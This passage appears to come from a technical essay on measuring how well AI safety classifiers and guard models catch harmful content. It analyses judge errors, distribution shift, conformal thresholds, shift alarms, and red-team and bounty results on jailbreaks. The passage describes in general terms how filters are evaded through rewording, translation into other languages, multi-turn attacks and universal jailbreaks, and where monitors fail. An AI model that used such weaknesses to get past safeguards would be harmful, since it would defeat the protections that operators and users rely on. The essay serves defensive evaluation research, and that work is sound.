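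The evidence that judges make the same mistakes is stronger. For each judge, the researchers examined the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Three of the judges had an overall accuracy between 51% and 59%, but their accuracy on those replies was between 17% and 30%. If the judges had erred independently, the two accuracies would have been about the same. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A majority vote cannot correct such errors, and a Dawid–Skene model would overestimate the judges' accuracy because they agree.

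Errors by the judge can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Best-of-N produces so many replies that the judge will probably mislabel some as harmful even if none is. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it ranked last once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

To make evaluations more dependable, the researchers selected the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This may help people who compare attacks, but it is risky for measuring a filter's recall. The language models used as judges were less accurate on the 59 discarded requests, and a filter built on a similar model may miss many of them. To include such requests, an evaluator will need people to label random samples of the replies the judge flagged and the replies it passed, separately for each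 kind of attack.

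## Recall on text unlike the test set

Even with a large test set and correct labels, a measured recall applies only to text like the text in the test. What users send can differ from it in four ways:

- The mix of harms changes, for example when fraud becomes more common and insults less so.
- The wording changes within one kind of harm, for example when users adopt new slang for a drug.
- The policy changes, so that the operator now forbids something the test labels treat as harmless.
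- The format changes. A developer may have tested the classifier on single English prompts, but in use it has to read other languages, long conversations or agent traces, which are logs of the steps an AI system takes when it uses tools for a user.

A change in the mix of harms is the easiest to correct for, because the classifier's recall on each kind of harm stays the same. New wording or a new format can lower recall on a familiar kind of harm. A new policy changes which messages count as misses, even if the messages and flags stay the same.

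### When the mix of harms changes

Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall for each kind of harm:

*R* = *q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*r*ₖ

where *q* is the share of harmful items that belong to a kind and *r* is the classifier's recall on that kind.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, measured recall separately for eight kinds of harm. A guard model called MD-Judge caught 98.9% of violent prompts but only 43.1% of profane ones. EthicalEye, a much smaller model, caught 18.6% of violent prompts and 92.3% of profane ones. Their overall recall on two invented mixes of these prompts would be:

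| Harmful prompts | MD-Judge | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|
| 80% violent, 20% profane | 88% | 33% |
| 20% violent, 80% profane | 54% | 78% |

If a service's harmful traffic moved from the first mix to the second, MD-Judge's recall would fall from 88% to 54% and EthicalEye would become the better filter.

An operator who knows the mix in its own traffic can correct for this by reweighting the test set. Each test item gets a weight equal to its kind's share of harmful traffic divided by its kind's share of the test set. Suppose the test set has 800 violent and 200 profane prompts, and the traffic has the opposite mix. Each violent prompt then counts 0.25 times and each profane prompt four times. MD-Judge catches 791 of the violent prompts and 86 of the profane ones, so its reweighted recall is

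(791 × 0.25 + 86 × 4) / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4) = 54%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends mostly on 200 prompts. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 308, so the 1,000 prompts give an estimate roughly as precise as one from 308 equally weighted prompts.

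Finding out the traffic's mix is harder, because it has to include the harmful messages the filter missed. Counting only flagged messages overstates the share of the kinds that the filter catches well. With the second mix, 20% of the harmful messages are violent, but 36% of the harmful messages MD-Judge catches would be violent. Dividing the number of catches of each kind by the test recall for that kind removes this bias, but only if recall on each kind is the same in live traffic as in the test.

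Reweighting cannot help with a kind of harm that is absent from the test set, because there are no items to give more weight. If absent kinds make up a share *a* of harmful traffic, and recall on the rest is *r*, overall recall can be anywhere from (1 − *a*)*r* to (1 − *a*)*r* + *a*. For example, if absent kinds make up 20% of harmful traffic and recall on the rest is 95%, overall recall is between 76% and 96%. The same applies to new wording for a familiar harm if the test set has no examples of that wording.

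Developers often split one collection at random into training and test items, so every kind of harm in the test also appears in training. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared this with a stricter split. They used 393 requests in seven categories to train predictors to tell from a request's text whether a given language model would answer it harmfully. With random splits, a request that had produced a harmful answer scored higher than one that had not in 86% of pairs. This fell to 65% when the test requests came from categories left out of training. Guessing would give 50%. These predictors are for choosing which model should answer a request, not for filtering, but a developer could test a filter in the same way by leaving out one kind of harm at a time.

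### De-identification software at a new hospital

De-identification researchers can test software on unfamiliar text by using notes from another hospital, since each hospital has its own doctors, place names, abbreviations and templates. Neamatullah and colleagues' software missed most locations when run without its lists of local names.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes in cross-institute settings*, trained models on the 2014 i2b2 records and tested them on notes from University of Florida Health. The F-measure fell from about 0.95 on the i2b2 test records to about 0.86 on the Florida notes. It rose to about 0.93 after they adapted the models with Florida notes and resources.

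Software may score low on new text because the text is unfamiliar to it or because the text is harder for any software. The 2016 CEGS N-GRID shared task, described in *De-identification of psychiatric intake records* (Stubbs, Filannino and Uzuner, 2017), helped to separate the two explanations. Nine teams first ran their existing systems, unchanged, on 600 psychiatric records that were new to the teams. The best F-measure was 0.799. Teams then had two months to train on labelled records from the same source, and the best F-measure on further records was 0.914.

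The best system in 2014 had scored 0.964 on a different set of notes. Training on the new records therefore recovered about two-thirds of the difference, which suggests that most of the difference arose because the systems were unfamiliar with those records. The rest may be because psychiatric notes are harder. The comparison is rough because the teams and test records differed between rounds, and an F-measure does not show how much of the change was in recall.

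### Open guard models on shared benchmarks

Similar gaps appear when researchers test published guard models on text the developers did not choose, but the cause is often less clear. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open models on 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe prompts from four public datasets. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest recall, 84%. Meta's Llama Guard caught 33% of the unsafe prompts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 25%, and MetaHateBERT, built only to detect hate speech, caught 16%.

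About 73% of the unsafe prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, and Harsh and colleagues counted these as unsafe if an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Qwen Guard's recall on the whole benchmark would be 92% with a cut-off of 0.7 and 71% with a cut-off of 0.3. GPT-OSS Safeguard did worst on threats and profanity, and caught only 9% of the profane prompts. A model whose policy permits swearing would score badly on this benchmark even if it applied that policy perfectly. These figures therefore do not show that GPT-OSS Safeguard would miss 75% of the harm that an operator wants to block.

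Qwen Guard's result also depends on how the researchers counted one of its labels. It can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and they counted controversial as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have been 47%. Counting it as unsafe produces many false alarms. The published counts imply that Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the safe prompts, compared with about 21% for GPT-OSS Safeguard.

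The ranking depends on the mix as well, as this comparison with WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows:

| Dataset | Unsafe prompts | Qwen Guard's recall | WildGuard's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 100% | 100% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 55% | 100% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 80% | 67% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 95% | 93% |
| All prompts pooled | 43,393 | 84% | 74% |
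| Plain average of the four datasets | | 82% | 90% |

Qwen Guard missed almost half of the StrongREJECT prompts, which are requests that a language model should refuse. These prompts are so few that the misses hardly affect its pooled recall. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains, including finance, law and code generation, and found that their F-measures also varied widely from one category of risk to another.

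*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Part of any such drop in accuracy could come from the mix, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. The paper's totals allow a rough calculation of recall:

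| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell about as much as its accuracy. Google's ShieldGemma-9B lost 28 points of accuracy but less than ten points of recall. It was poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets but good at passing harmless ones, and the new set had very few harmless prompts.

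Young suggests contamination as one possible reason for Qwen3Guard-8B's fall, but says that the study cannot prove it. If the model's training data included the public prompts, it may have learned those prompts rather than how to recognise harm.

The new prompts may also be harder. Many of them set a request in a business or research context, and across all the models 87% of the harmful business prompts got through. Young wrote the prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed.

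Differences in labeling could also explain some of the gap. The paper gives "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as an example of a new prompt that models fail to detect. Many reviewers would call that question harmless. The annotators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89), but reviewers applying another operator's policy might label the same prompts differently.

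A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts in the same plain style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard-8B still caught about 90% of them, contamination would probably not explain the gap. Training the model on some of the business prompts and testing it on others, as in the 2016 de-identification task, would show how much of the remaining gap came from unfamiliarity.

A small gap between a classifier's results on public and new prompts does not necessarily mean it detects harmful prompts well, because a filter that flagged prompts at random would have the same recall on any set. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points of accuracy on new prompts, so Young rates it the best at handling new attacks, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts.

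Cross-dataset tests give developers more control over what data a model has been trained on. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of a guard model, each on one public dataset, and tested them within and outside their training domain. They report clear gains over other guards outside that domain. This design keeps the test prompts out of the guard's own training, although the underlying general-purpose model may already have been trained on public datasets.

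### Other languages, long conversations and agent traces

Translating a harmful request can hide it from one filter but not from another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity. One of these, MTK, caught 75% of harmful prompts in Zulu when reading Llama-3's activity, but only 3% when reading Llama-2's. In both cases, the researchers set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users.

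Giving a classifier the whole conversation does not always help it catch a harmful request spread over several messages. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 on simulated attacks, at a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. An unsafe reply reached the user in 48% of the attacks when the classifier read only the latest exchange, and in 73% when it also read the earlier ones. On one set of attacks written by people, the extra context made little difference (41% without it and 37% with it).

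Agent traces differ even more from ordinary prompts. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took a small guard model trained on prompts and replies, rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent traces, and trained the model further on the original and rewritten versions. Its F-measure on a separate benchmark of agent traces rose by 57 points out of 100, so it was at most 43 before. It rose by 61 points on a benchmark where the model has to apply a written policy. Performance on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

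The 1,000 cases came from ordinary prompt-and-reply datasets, so the original model probably struggled with traces more because of their format than because the harms were unfamiliar. Specialised training carried over poorly between formats. A guard trained to detect policy violations did well on one policy benchmark but failed on agent traces.

### When the harmless text changes

Recall can also fall when only the harmless messages change, because developers usually set thresholds to limit false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was reading.

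The researchers then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. For Llama-2, this cut MTK's average recall across 12 families of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%. MTK therefore cannot have both a recall of 96.5% and a false positive rate of 5% on real traffic. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read internal activity averaged more than 42% recall.

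The 57% is itself an average over very different results, from 3% for the Zulu prompts to 96% for jailbreaks collected from the internet.

Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses can raise its recall on that attack but lower its recall on others. The detector MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. For Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the stored harmful examples with ones resembling that family, recall on the family rose to 100%, but average recall on the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. For Mistral, another language model, the same change lowered recall on the targeted family from 44% to 32%, and on the others from 47% to 10%.

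### Shift alarms

An operator can watch for shift without labelling any messages by checking whether the classifier's scores have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that works as follows:

1. Store the classifier's scores for the first 100 or 200 messages.
2. Keep a moving window of the same number of recent scores.
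3. For every possible score, calculate the share of stored scores and the share of recent scores at or below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Raise an alarm if that statistic exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit by running the alarm on 50 streams with no shift, so that only about 3% of them would have exceeded it.

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 694 of them (87%), the alarm sounded after the shift began and did not sound on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm took about 40 messages on average to sound. The other 106 tests failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

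These tests were much easier than live monitoring. Each stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the alarm was detecting a large increase in harmful text rather than a fall in recall. If a share *p* of traffic changes, the underlying difference between the score distributions before and after is at most *p*. In a service where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a complete change in the harmful text could shift the distribution by at most 0.001. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.1 between two sets of 100 varied scores.

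Leong found that the alarm detected 80% of steady, partial shifts only when at least 20% of messages changed. In a simulation, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of messages after about 930 messages. That 4% is still 40 times the share of harmful conversations in the example.

Ordinary changes in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed harmless text from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4% to 23%. A new kind of harmful message that scores like harmless text may not change the scores noticeably, so recall can fall without setting off the alarm. When the alarm does go off, the operator still has to label a fresh sample to find out what changed.

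### Conformal guarantees and what they assume

Conformal methods set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the shape of the score distribution. To guarantee an average recall of at least 95%, a developer could take these steps:

1. Collect 99 harmful conversations that played no part in training the classifier. These are the calibration set.
2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
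3. Set the threshold at the 95th score, so that the classifier flags at least 95 of the 99.
4. Flag every new conversation that scores at or above the threshold.

If a new harmful conversation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The classifier flags it in 95 of those positions, so it has a 95% chance of being flagged. More generally, to reach a target recall γ with *n* calibration conversations, the classifier must flag at least (*n* + 1)γ of them.

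The argument requires the old and new conversations to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of what the developer observes. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 conversations per set, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold whose true recall is below 91%.

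Conf-Guard applies this method to attacks that unfold over several turns. The system scores the conversation after each turn and stops it if the score crosses the threshold. The guarantee covers the share of attacks that the system stops before the user sees an unsafe reply. Only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so turns within a conversation can depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could make conversations exchangeable by hiring attackers at random from a fixed pool. The guarantee would then apply to attacks by people from that pool, but real users may attack differently.

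The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting that the researchers tested. It sometimes failed when they calibrated the system on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. They created this mismatch deliberately, but a real service would face one whenever users found a new attack strategy.

A system can meet the guarantee by stopping every conversation, so the false positive rate also matters. When allowed to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the best version let through 3% of attacks in one simulated dataset and 47% in a dataset of attacks written by people. Guaranteeing high recall on the second dataset would mean stopping many more harmless conversations.

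Other conformal filters are calibrated on harmless examples, so their guarantee covers false positives instead of recall. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated phishing filters on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target of flagging at most 1% of such emails. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the scores, an ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the phishing and spam. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% under the ordinary threshold to 56.4% under the conformal one, because the model gave only ten distinct scores and the threshold could only move from one score to the next.

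When the calibration and test emails came from different sources, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of the 1% target. Bista and colleagues show that in such cases the rate is at most the target plus ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions of legitimate email. An operator would have to know ε to use this bound, and it does not cover recall.

Failures of exchangeability sometimes show up in the classifier's output, although the guarantee itself includes no check for them. Some conformal classifiers return a set of plausible labels, which can be empty. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports tests of such classifiers on new datasets without recalibration, in which 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. With exchangeable data, at most about 10% should have been empty, so an operator could have spotted the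 problem without labelling any of the new data.

Leong tested label sets on safety classifiers, aiming for the sets to include the correct label 90% of the time. With Llama Guard 3, they did so for 89% of messages before the shift but about 18% of harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased. The labels changed along with the wording. All the calibration messages were harmless and all the paraphrased prompts were labelled harmful, so the 90% guarantee had never covered harmful text. Some of the paraphrases were also just the language model's refusals to rewrite the prompt.

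In theory, reweighting the calibration messages can restore the guarantee. The operator trains a model to distinguish calibration messages from new ones, then gives more weight to calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. In Leong's tests, this failed for three of the four classifiers. The model separated calibration messages from new ones so completely that every calibration message received the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had almost no effect.

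The method worked better when Leong compressed each message's numerical representation to 32 dimensions. On a set of public jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that included the correct label rose from 56% to 89%. A check on one classifier suggested that the original failure was partly caused by having too few messages for so many dimensions. The model could separate two random halves of the same harmless data with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

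A threshold can also adapt over time, becoming stricter after errors and looser after a run of correct decisions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds on tasks such as trivia questions. When the data changed gradually, the fixed threshold missed its error target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in only one. When the data switched to a different dataset, both missed it in 14 of 16 runs, and the runs that met it did so by withholding nearly every answer. Adapting a threshold also requires knowing which decisions were wrong, but the operator of a safety classifier seldom learns what it missed.

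## Recall when people rewrite text to get past the filter

A user blocked by a filter learns which wording fails and can try another, whereas ordinary drift changes the text a filter reads without anyone trying to evade the filter. A recall figure for rewritten text means little unless we know how many attempts it covers and who made them.

### Average, worst-case and budgeted recall

Take a harmful request *x*, and let *H*(*x*) be the set of all rewordings that still ask for the same harmful thing. An evaluator could report any of three numbers:

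- Average recall is the share of a fixed list of rewordings that the filter flags.
- Worst-case recall is the share of requests for which the filter flags every rewording in *H*(*x*).
- Budgeted recall is the share of requests for which the filter flags all of the first *k* attempts by a particular opponent.

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and the filter misses 60 of the 2,000. Average recall is 97%. If the 60 misses are all the rewordings of three requests, the filter stops every listed rewording of the other 97. If the misses fall on 60 different requests, a user who tried all 20 rewordings of each request would get 60 of the 100 requests through, and worst-case recall on the list would be 40%.

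True worst-case recall can't be higher than the figure for the list, because *H*(*x*) also contains the rewordings the evaluator didn't think of. It is probably close to zero for most filters, because there are so many ways to ask for the same thing that a filter could hardly flag them all and still pass ordinary text. An evaluator can disprove a claim of perfect worst-case recall by finding one missed rewording, but can't prove the claim however many rewordings the filter flags.

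At *k* = 1, budgeted recall equals recall on the opponent's first attempt. It falls or stays level as *k* grows, but never drops below worst-case recall. It is the measure closest to what an operator wants to know, but it depends on the opponent. A casual user and a chemist with automated tools would produce different figures for the same filter and the same *k*.

Most published recall figures are averages over fixed sets. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to attack its own system. None of these red-teamers' work had been used to train the classifiers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. The exchanges already existed, so nobody had adjusted them to get past that probe. The test therefore measures how well the probe stops old attacks. The researchers warn that relying only on synthetic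 benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases.

Some developers separate fixed attacks from ones that take place over several turns of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations in different sections. A multi-turn test comes closer to measuring budgeted recall if the attacker can react to what the system does.

### Checking that the harm survives

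A rewording can get past a filter because it is no longer harmful, having become vague or turned into an innocent question. Counting it as a miss lowers measured recall, as any harmless item labelled harmful does. For example, if a fifth of the rewordings were no longer harmful and the filter flagged a fifth of those, a true recall of 95% would be measured as 80%.

Someone therefore has to compare each rewording with the original request, preferably without knowing whether the filter flagged it. Leaving this check to a language model is risky, since people rejected most of the "harmful" labels an automated judge gave in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A team that generates thousands of rewordings and trusts a similar judge could report hundreds of harmless rewordings as misses.

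The reply also needs checking, since heavy disguise can confuse the guarded model as well as the filter. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without disguise, 32.3% under one disguising attack and 49% under another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack preserved about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. The researchers expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

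Both of Anthropic's papers on constitutional classifiers grade replies against a rubric. A language model writes the rubric, which lists the specific information a full answer should contain, and a grader gives points for each item in the reply. The reply counts as harmful if it scores at least half of what a model without safeguards would score. Sharma and colleagues show the grader giving 6 points out of 12 to an answer in French, so a change of language alone does not hide the content from the grader.

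The threshold of half the points is arbitrary. A reply could earn half the points but lack the one step that makes the rest usable, or earn a third and include that step. Changing the threshold also changes the result. In the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues organised, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got answers to more than six questions.

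The evaluator also has to check what reached the user. In one case reported to Sharma and colleagues, the classifier flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. The report at first seemed to describe a complete break.

In the test on 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues graded the whole reply but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, however late. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

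### A hundred attempts at a 1% miss rate

If a filter has a 1% miss rate and a user makes 100 independent attempts to get past it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the filter could also have a 1% miss rate because it always misses one request in 100, however the user words it, and always catches the other 99. In that case, 100 attempts at each request would get 1% of the requests through, the same as one attempt.

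Real filters probably fall between these extremes. The last column below is for a filter where 10% of requests have a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and the rest never pass, so the average chance across requests is also 1%.

| Attempts per request | Independent attempts | Same requests always pass | One request in ten is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
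| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per request measures only the first row of the table, which is the same in every column. Two attempts are enough to start distinguishing the columns. If an evaluator writes two rewordings of each of 10,000 requests and the filter misses 1% of rewordings, it should miss both versions of about one request if attempts are independent, 100 if the same requests always pass, and ten in the mixed case. Among requests whose first rewording passed, the second would also pass 1%, 100% and 10% of the time, respectively.

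The two rewordings have to differ. A classifier that reads only the prompt normally gives identical text the same score, so sending it twice adds no information. If the classifier also reads the reply, its verdict on the same prompt may change, because the language model can word its reply differently each time.

An evaluator can also use a longer series of attempts to check whether the opponent is learning, by plotting the share of requests still blocked after each attempt. If attempts are independent, that share falls by the same proportion each time, here 1% of what remains. It levels off if some requests never pass. If the opponent learns from earlier flags what the filter reacts to, the share falls faster as the attempts go on, and a calculation based on the first attempt's miss rate underestimates how many requests get through.

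To draw this curve, the evaluator needs a log that records, for each attempt, which request it belongs to, who made it, where it falls in the sequence, and whether the text was still harmful. Totals alone are not enough, such as those in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The tracker covers a public contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, and only 1,179 participants (26%) had at least one success.

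Independent attempts could produce the same totals if most participants tried a few messages and gave up while a small group sent thousands. With a 2.8% chance per message, a person who sent 11 messages would have only a 27% chance of succeeding. If every participant had sent close to the average of about 1,260 messages, almost all of them would have succeeded, and the totals would rule out independence.

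The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. They may have found something that worked and kept using it, or they may have just sent most of the messages. The number of attempts per person, and each person's success rate before and after their first break, would help distinguish these explanations.

The pooled 2.8% also combines results from very different models. Messages succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3% of the time and against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% of the time. These rates are for whole systems, including the model's own refusals, so they are not miss rates for a filter.

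Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks report that the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra within one attempt is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 100 attempts would be about 76% for chemical weapons and 95% for biological weapons. The chances would not grow with more attempts if the same few requests always got through.

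### Counting serious breaks

A person planning to make a weapon needs answers to many questions. Suppose there are eight, the user makes 100 independent attempts at each, and the classifier misses 1% of attempts. The user has a 63% chance of getting any given answer, but less than a 3% chance of getting all eight. If a single prompting strategy works on every question, the user needs to find it only once. In its two papers, Anthropic therefore had red-teamers search for such strategies, called universal jailbreaks, and measured how often the red-teamers succeeded instead of recall.

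Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six questions that were harmful under the half-score rule. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found by the number of queries the red-teamers had sent. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that vulnerabilities are found at random, at a constant rate per query.

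| System | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include the range from 10.0 to 20.5 per million. The combined rate for all campaigns, 12.4 per million, is in that range, so the counts do not rule out that the four systems are equally hard to break.

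Overlapping intervals don't show that the systems are equal, and a direct comparison is more informative. If the first two systems had the same true rate, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of their 15 finds about 25% of the time. The same comparison between the first and final systems gives 15%. Together, the three newer systems had eight finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the true rates were the same, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence of an improvement, though it is slightly weaker if the pooling was chosen after seeing the data.

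The comparison here also depends on which attacks are counted. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system answered all eight questions, as did one of the two on the exchange classifier. Counting only these attacks, the rates are 5.8 and 4.4 per million, which are nearly the same.

The true uncertainty is greater than the Poisson intervals show. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries to refine one idea, and one talented person may submit several related attacks, so finds are not independent events spread evenly over the queries. The query count also depends on working habits, since someone who automates the work will send far more queries per idea than someone who thinks for an hour between messages.

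The campaigns also differed in ways that could have moved the rate in either direction. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues:

- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave red-teamers sample questions with their rubrics
- gave them access that used up no credits
- raised the top prize to $35,000
- paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for attacks that answered fewer.

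Better information and bigger prizes should increase the number of high-risk attacks reported. Lower pay for partial attacks could reduce it, because an attack that answers six questions counts as high-risk but had become less profitable to report. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. The researchers doubt that this change had much effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because the earlier paper found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

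A fairer comparison would randomly assign red-teamers from one pool to the systems, during the same weeks and with the same questions and prizes. It would also need many more finds than the 21 from all four campaigns combined. If one system's true rate were half another's and both received the same number of queries, a test at the 5% significance level would need roughly 70 finds in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

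### When nobody finds a break

In the campaign against Anthropic's final system, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. By the rule of three, finding no such attack in 198,000 queries would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below about 15 per million queries at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to similar queries from these red-teamers under these rules, and it doesn't limit the filter's miss rate.

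One reason is that the two numbers measure different events. A filter can let many harmful replies through without any single strategy working on all eight questions. The one high-risk attack on the final system got at least six answers. Sharma and colleagues also report that their red-teamers extracted some harmful information, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The other reason is that the rule of three assumes random draws. Red-teamers choose what to try, and they may all overlook the same approach. Rewordings they never tried could get past the filter every time without affecting their results.

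In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no attack drew answers to all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore did not show that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

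A developer could reply that nobody needs a filter with perfect worst-case recall. It matters in practice whether the people likely to attempt something terrible can find a break before they give up, and a long failed search by skilled, well-paid people is evidence about that. For the first paper, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

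If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate per hour of such work, finding none in 4,720 hours would mean a rate below one per 1,570 hours, at 95% confidence. At the low end of the estimate, the rate would be below one per 1,080 hours. If all 405 people made a serious attempt, the same calculation would mean that at most about 0.7% of people like them would succeed with similar effort.

This reply is a good one, provided we interpret the result in light of the effort that produced it. The bound describes what people like the participants could do with the tools of that time, so an outsider with a better idea could still get past the filter. It also applies only to the prototype they attacked, which refused substantially more requests than later versions because the researchers had put robustness first. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a filter that people could use every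 day.

### Hours and dollars

Time-to-break figures are easy to misread because they often cover only the people who succeeded. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. Including those who failed, red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on that system, a rate of one high-risk attack per 1,736 hours. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

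The average for the earlier systems has the same limitation. The four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours, by the red-teamers' own accounts. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, which looks worse than the exchange classifier's result, but the comparison is between two attacks and five.

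The time needed to break a system can show progress that worst-case recall would hide. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports that every system tested could be broken, so all of them failed by worst-case recall. But the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse.

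Davies also found that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. An operator therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak, and has to repeat the test with each release.

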